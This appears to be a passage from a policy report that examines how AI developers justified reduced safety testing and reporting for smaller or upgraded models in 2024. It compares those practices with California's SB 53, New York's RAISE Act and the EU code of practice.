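In June, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below 4x, which could mean 1.5x or 3.9x. The difference matters more when the last tested model was closer to a capability threshold. Anthropic's October 2024 policy accounts for this. If an assessment shows that a model is just below a capability threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training to less than the usual 4x until ASL-3 safeguards are ready. "Below 4x" is therefore reassuring only if the developer also reports how far the last tested model was from the threshold.

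A second difficulty is that Anthropic compared the June model with Claude 3 Opus but did not say in October which model it was comparing the upgrade with. If the June model had just under 4x the effective compute of Opus, and the October upgrade had just under 4x that of the June model, the upgrade would have almost 16x the effective compute of Opus. Anthropic could still have truthfully reported each time that the model was below the 4x trigger. Restarting the count from the June model is legitimate only if the June tests amounted to a full assessment.

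The real total was probably much lower, because the upgrade seems to use its predecessor's pretrained model. That would make K₂ about 1 under Anthropic's 2024 definition, but this figure would exclude everything Anthropic added after pretraining.

### How much post-training can add

Anthropic's 2024 policy links to a study of this problem, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues. They reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use tools, better prompting, and choosing the best of several answers. To compare the techniques, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. The estimate was more than 5x for most techniques and more than 20x for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

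A single technique can thus add more than 4x, which would trigger a comprehensive assessment if it came from pretraining. Anthropic addressed this with the six-month condition, which relies on fairly steady progress. It informally estimated that post-training improvements were worth 3x a year, so a 5x gain equals about 18 months of average progress (12 × ln 5 / ln 3). A developer could add that much in one release a few weeks after its last assessment without meeting either condition.

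These figures need some caution because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Different techniques also help with different tasks, so a 5x gain on one benchmark does not make a model 5x better at everything. The gains from several techniques may also overlap.

The October upgrade shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. It improved at coding, and its computer-use score rose when Anthropic changed only the prompt and the number of steps.

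Anthropic tried to allow for such gains by including headroom in its comprehensive assessments, in case someone improved a model in the months after testing, either through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products or after stealing it. It said these effects were very difficult to estimate. Because the headroom is part of an assessment, it gives no extra protection when a new model is exempt and the last assessment is old.

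The trigger argument is therefore an incomplete account of what Anthropic's policy required, and it is weak evidence about what the new models could do. Anthropic's tests were better evidence. Since Anthropic ran them anyway, its use of the trigger mainly affected how much it felt obliged to publish.

### A more capable model had already passed

OpenAI came closest to giving this reason when it described GPT-4o mini through GPT-4o, although it wrote about shared safeguards and never argued that the smaller model was weaker. Relying on another model's results is sound if four conditions hold:

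- The tested model is at least as able as the new one in every risk domain, and not just on average.
- The testers elicited the tested model's abilities about as thoroughly as a determined user could elicit the new model's.
- The two models have similar safeguards, tools and fine-tuning access.
- The tested model's results are public, so that others can check the inference.

The closer the larger model's test result is to the threshold for a dangerous ability, the more strictly a developer needs to show the first two. The smaller model is dangerous only if it beats the larger one by more than the gap between that result and the threshold. If the gap is wide, ordinary benchmarks may be enough to show that this is very unlikely, but if it is narrow, the developer needs to test the smaller model in that domain.

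The second condition is easy to overlook. If a larger model was tested only with simple prompts, a smaller model can exceed its results after weeks of fine-tuning. Small models are also cheap to fine-tune and to run many times on the same problem, so an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts with them.

European regulators have since written a version of this argument into a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk if:

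- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on light benchmarks of both general ability and abilities specific to the risk;
- it knows of no other difference, including in safeguards or in how the model tends to behave, that would materially increase the risk.

The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The requirement for benchmarks specific to the risk is the most useful part, because a company has to run at least a few quick dangerous-capability tests on a small model before it can skip the expensive ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify that first measurement.

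The code is more lenient about the reference model. That model should normally have gone through a full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. But the European Commission accepts a model that was on the market before the code came out, if the company knows it well and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could qualify this way, however thorough their testing was. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

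The next table applies the four conditions to the best available reference model for each release, whether or not the developer cited it.

| Release | Best available tested model | At least as able in every risk domain? | Comparable elicitation? | Similar safeguards and access? | Results public at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | No | Doubtful, since Anthropic thought it had under-elicited Opus | Unknown | Mostly |
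| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Probably, with persuasion least certain | Unknown | Safeguards yes, according to OpenAI; customers were about to get fine-tuning | No |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Unknown | No, it refused less and could operate a computer | Conclusion only |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Probably | Unknown | Mostly, with similar refusal rates and fewer abilities at launch | Conclusion only |
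| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Doubtful, since it was weaker on 10 of 13 general benchmarks | Unknown | Roughly, judging by small changes in content safety | Yes |

None of the five releases met all four conditions. For both Sonnet models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the inference fails at or near its first step because the older model was mostly weaker than the new one. A wide gap to the threshold could still make such a release safe, but the argument then depends on the sizes of the gap and the improvement, so the developer has to give both.

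Only GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku had a larger model that was better tested, so their developers could have made this argument if they had first published that model's scores.

Google's later card for Gemini 3 Flash comes closer to meeting the conditions, and it openly relies on results from Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind describes Flash as based on Pro, which makes a surprising difference between them less likely. But the card's automated content-safety tests compare Flash with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they do not show whether its safeguards are as strong as Pro's.

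### The release was only a preview

A preview can justify less documentation if fewer people can use the model or if they can do less harm with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only preview among the five releases, met neither condition for its main abilities. Developers and all Gemini users could use it from the first day. Google held back speech and image generation, but the most severe risks of a model like this come mainly from text and code.

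Google's position has some merit. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw or change it quickly, and calling it experimental warns customers that this may happen. Being able to act quickly limits how long a dangerous model stays available, but it can't undo the help someone has already received. Releasing a model only to a few trusted partners would reduce the risk much more, yet OpenAI published a system card for such a preview of GPT-5.6 in 2026.

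California's law on frontier AI, *California SB 53* (2025), has a narrower exception. Its definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. It would be a stretch to say that Google offered 2.0 Flash in the Gemini app primarily for evaluation. Google did use experimental releases to collect feedback, but most people who chose the model in the app presumably wanted help with their own tasks.

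A short delay is easier to defend. Under the EU code, companies acting in good faith may send their full report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late if they immediately send an interim version explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. Google took almost 90 weekdays to publish its card for 2.0 Flash. The GPT-4o card came 21 days, or 15 weekdays, after GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI published no interim reasoning about the smaller model, and GPT-4o itself had by then been available for almost three months.

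### The developers' side

Full testing takes a lot of skilled work. The European Commission suggests that, for most risks and methods, a team needs at least 20 business days to design or adapt its evaluations, run them and analyse the results. Four consecutive rounds of that length would take 112 calendar days, and Google released four Flash models in 106 days in 2026. Teams can work in parallel and reuse tests, so this comparison is rough, but it shows why a company would not want to repeat everything for each release.

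Anthropic's 2024 policy set out the principle behind lighter testing, that safeguards should be proportional to risk, with the strictest for the most dangerous models and more flexibility for the others. The EU code takes much the same approach. A company must assess a model throughout its life, but it does not have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and it may use lighter automated tests between full rounds.

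The 2024 models were also well below most of the thresholds, especially in hacking, so a modest error about which model was stronger would not have changed the decision to release. This argument is weaker for biology, where the upgraded Sonnet had already passed a human baseline in virology.

The cost of testing and a model's low ability are good reasons to test less, but weak reasons to publish less about tests already run. Anthropic had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its upgrade, and publishing a short table of scores would have added little work.

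### How the five compare with wider practice

Thin reporting was not limited to minor releases, as the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in three detailed flagship reports from 2025 show.

By the lower standard of addressing each of six points at all, the June addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, omitting only the scores. The October upgrade came second, followed by Haiku, for which Anthropic gave only the domains. OpenAI addressed none of the points for GPT-4o mini, and Google addressed none for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

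Other reviews compare what companies promise. In the March 2025 edition of its survey, METR found that nine of twelve company policies covered when or how often to run evaluations, and seven covered elicitation. Only six covered both, including the policies of all three developers discussed here. They therefore had some of the more complete policies in the industry, and the gaps in their 2024 documents came from how they applied those policies and reported on them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared leading companies' commitments and practices with the third draft of the EU code. Both reviews are organised around companies and policies, so neither measures how much less a company publishes about its smaller models.

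In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators note that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

### Where the law now draws the line

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and, according to the law firm ZwillGen, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the report must also summarise:

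- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its own safety framework;
- their results;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
- its other steps to follow the framework for that model.

A system card or model card can serve as the report. The developer decides what counts as a substantial modification, but must explain how in its published framework. This improves on October 2024, when readers did not know which condition Anthropic had applied.

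The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule would cover a statement like "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol", so a company would have good reason to check which condition it meant and what date it was counting from.

The law requires only modest disclosure. Legislators simplified the disclosure requirements during drafting, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and the final law encourages companies to follow industry best practices but doesn't require it. Anthropic's single page on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which listed the tests, gave the conclusion and named two outside testers, might well have met the requirements. A company whose framework called for no tests could presumably report that it had run none,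 which would still tell readers more than the GPT-4o mini launch post did.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same duty to report on new and substantially modified frontier models, in almost the same words. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

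An earlier version of the New York State Senate's bill also counted any smaller model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The amended act has no such clause. A distilled model can therefore be nearly as capable as the original frontier model and still fall outside the law, if its own training used too little compute and does not count as a modification of the original.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, counts Illinois as a third state with a law of this kind. Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. This reasonably supports letting developers define a substantial modification, since any fixed definition might soon be out of date. But a company can then choose a definition that exempts most of its upgrades, and readers can only object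 to the definition.

The EU code requires more for upgrades. Companies that sign it must update their report to the AI Office when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The European Commission's examples of such changes include further post-training, access to more tools and more computing power at the time of use. Before releasing a change it made deliberately, a company must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report. It must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

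But most of this information goes to the AI Office. Companies publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they need not publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. So for many small models, the public might not learn why the company had tested less, although the regulator would know.

### Which of the five would have needed a report

None of these rules applied in 2024. The table shows what they would have required if they had, leaving aside for now whether each model used enough training compute.

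| Release | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Report, as a new model | Full report; it outperformed Claude 3 Opus, so it would not easily count as similarly safe |
| GPT-4o mini | Report, as a new model | Report to the AI Office, probably with no public summary, if quick risk tests confirmed it was no stronger than GPT-4o |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Depends on Anthropic's definition of a substantial modification | Updated report before release, if the changes undermined the earlier safety case |
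| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Report, as a new model | Report to the AI Office, probably with no public summary, if quick risk tests confirmed it was no stronger than the upgraded Sonnet |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Report at the experimental release, unless evaluation was its primary purpose | Full report when Google placed it on the market |

The upgraded Sonnet is the hardest case under the American laws. Anthropic had found the model stronger in every risk domain and had added computer use, and a definition of "substantially modified" that excluded these changes would be of little use. Still, Anthropic could have pointed out that the name, price and probably the pretrained model had not changed. The EU code lists both the extra post-training and the new tool among its examples.

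The developers did not publish how much compute they used to train these models, so an outsider cannot apply the thresholds with certainty, but there is some indirect evidence. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter wrote that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered only a handful of models when the act passed in 2024. The American threshold is ten times as high. At the growth rate of 4.2x a year that Anthropic cited for the largest models, a tenfold increase takes about 19 months. So it is likely that none of the five models reached 10²⁶ operations, and that neither American law would have required a report on any of them.

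It is harder to tell whether the models passed the EU threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings it within the scope of the code's safety chapter. The two Sonnet models are the most likely to have passed that level, because they were larger than Haiku and outperformed Opus. The public evidence does not show whether GPT-4o mini, Haiku or Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

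The compute thresholds have one advantage over Anthropic's 4x trigger. California and New York count the original training run together with all later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a company cannot restart the count with each release. But training compute is a poor measure of how capable a small model has become through better methods. Claude 3.5 Haiku repaired software better than the larger Claude 3 Opus, and a rule based on training compute could easily have covered Opus and missed Haiku.

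Lawmakers and drafters have acknowledged this problem. California recognises in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, with a preference for definitions that people outside the company can verify. The EU chapter's drafters worry instead that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and they want the Commission to consider thresholds based on capabilities as well as compute.
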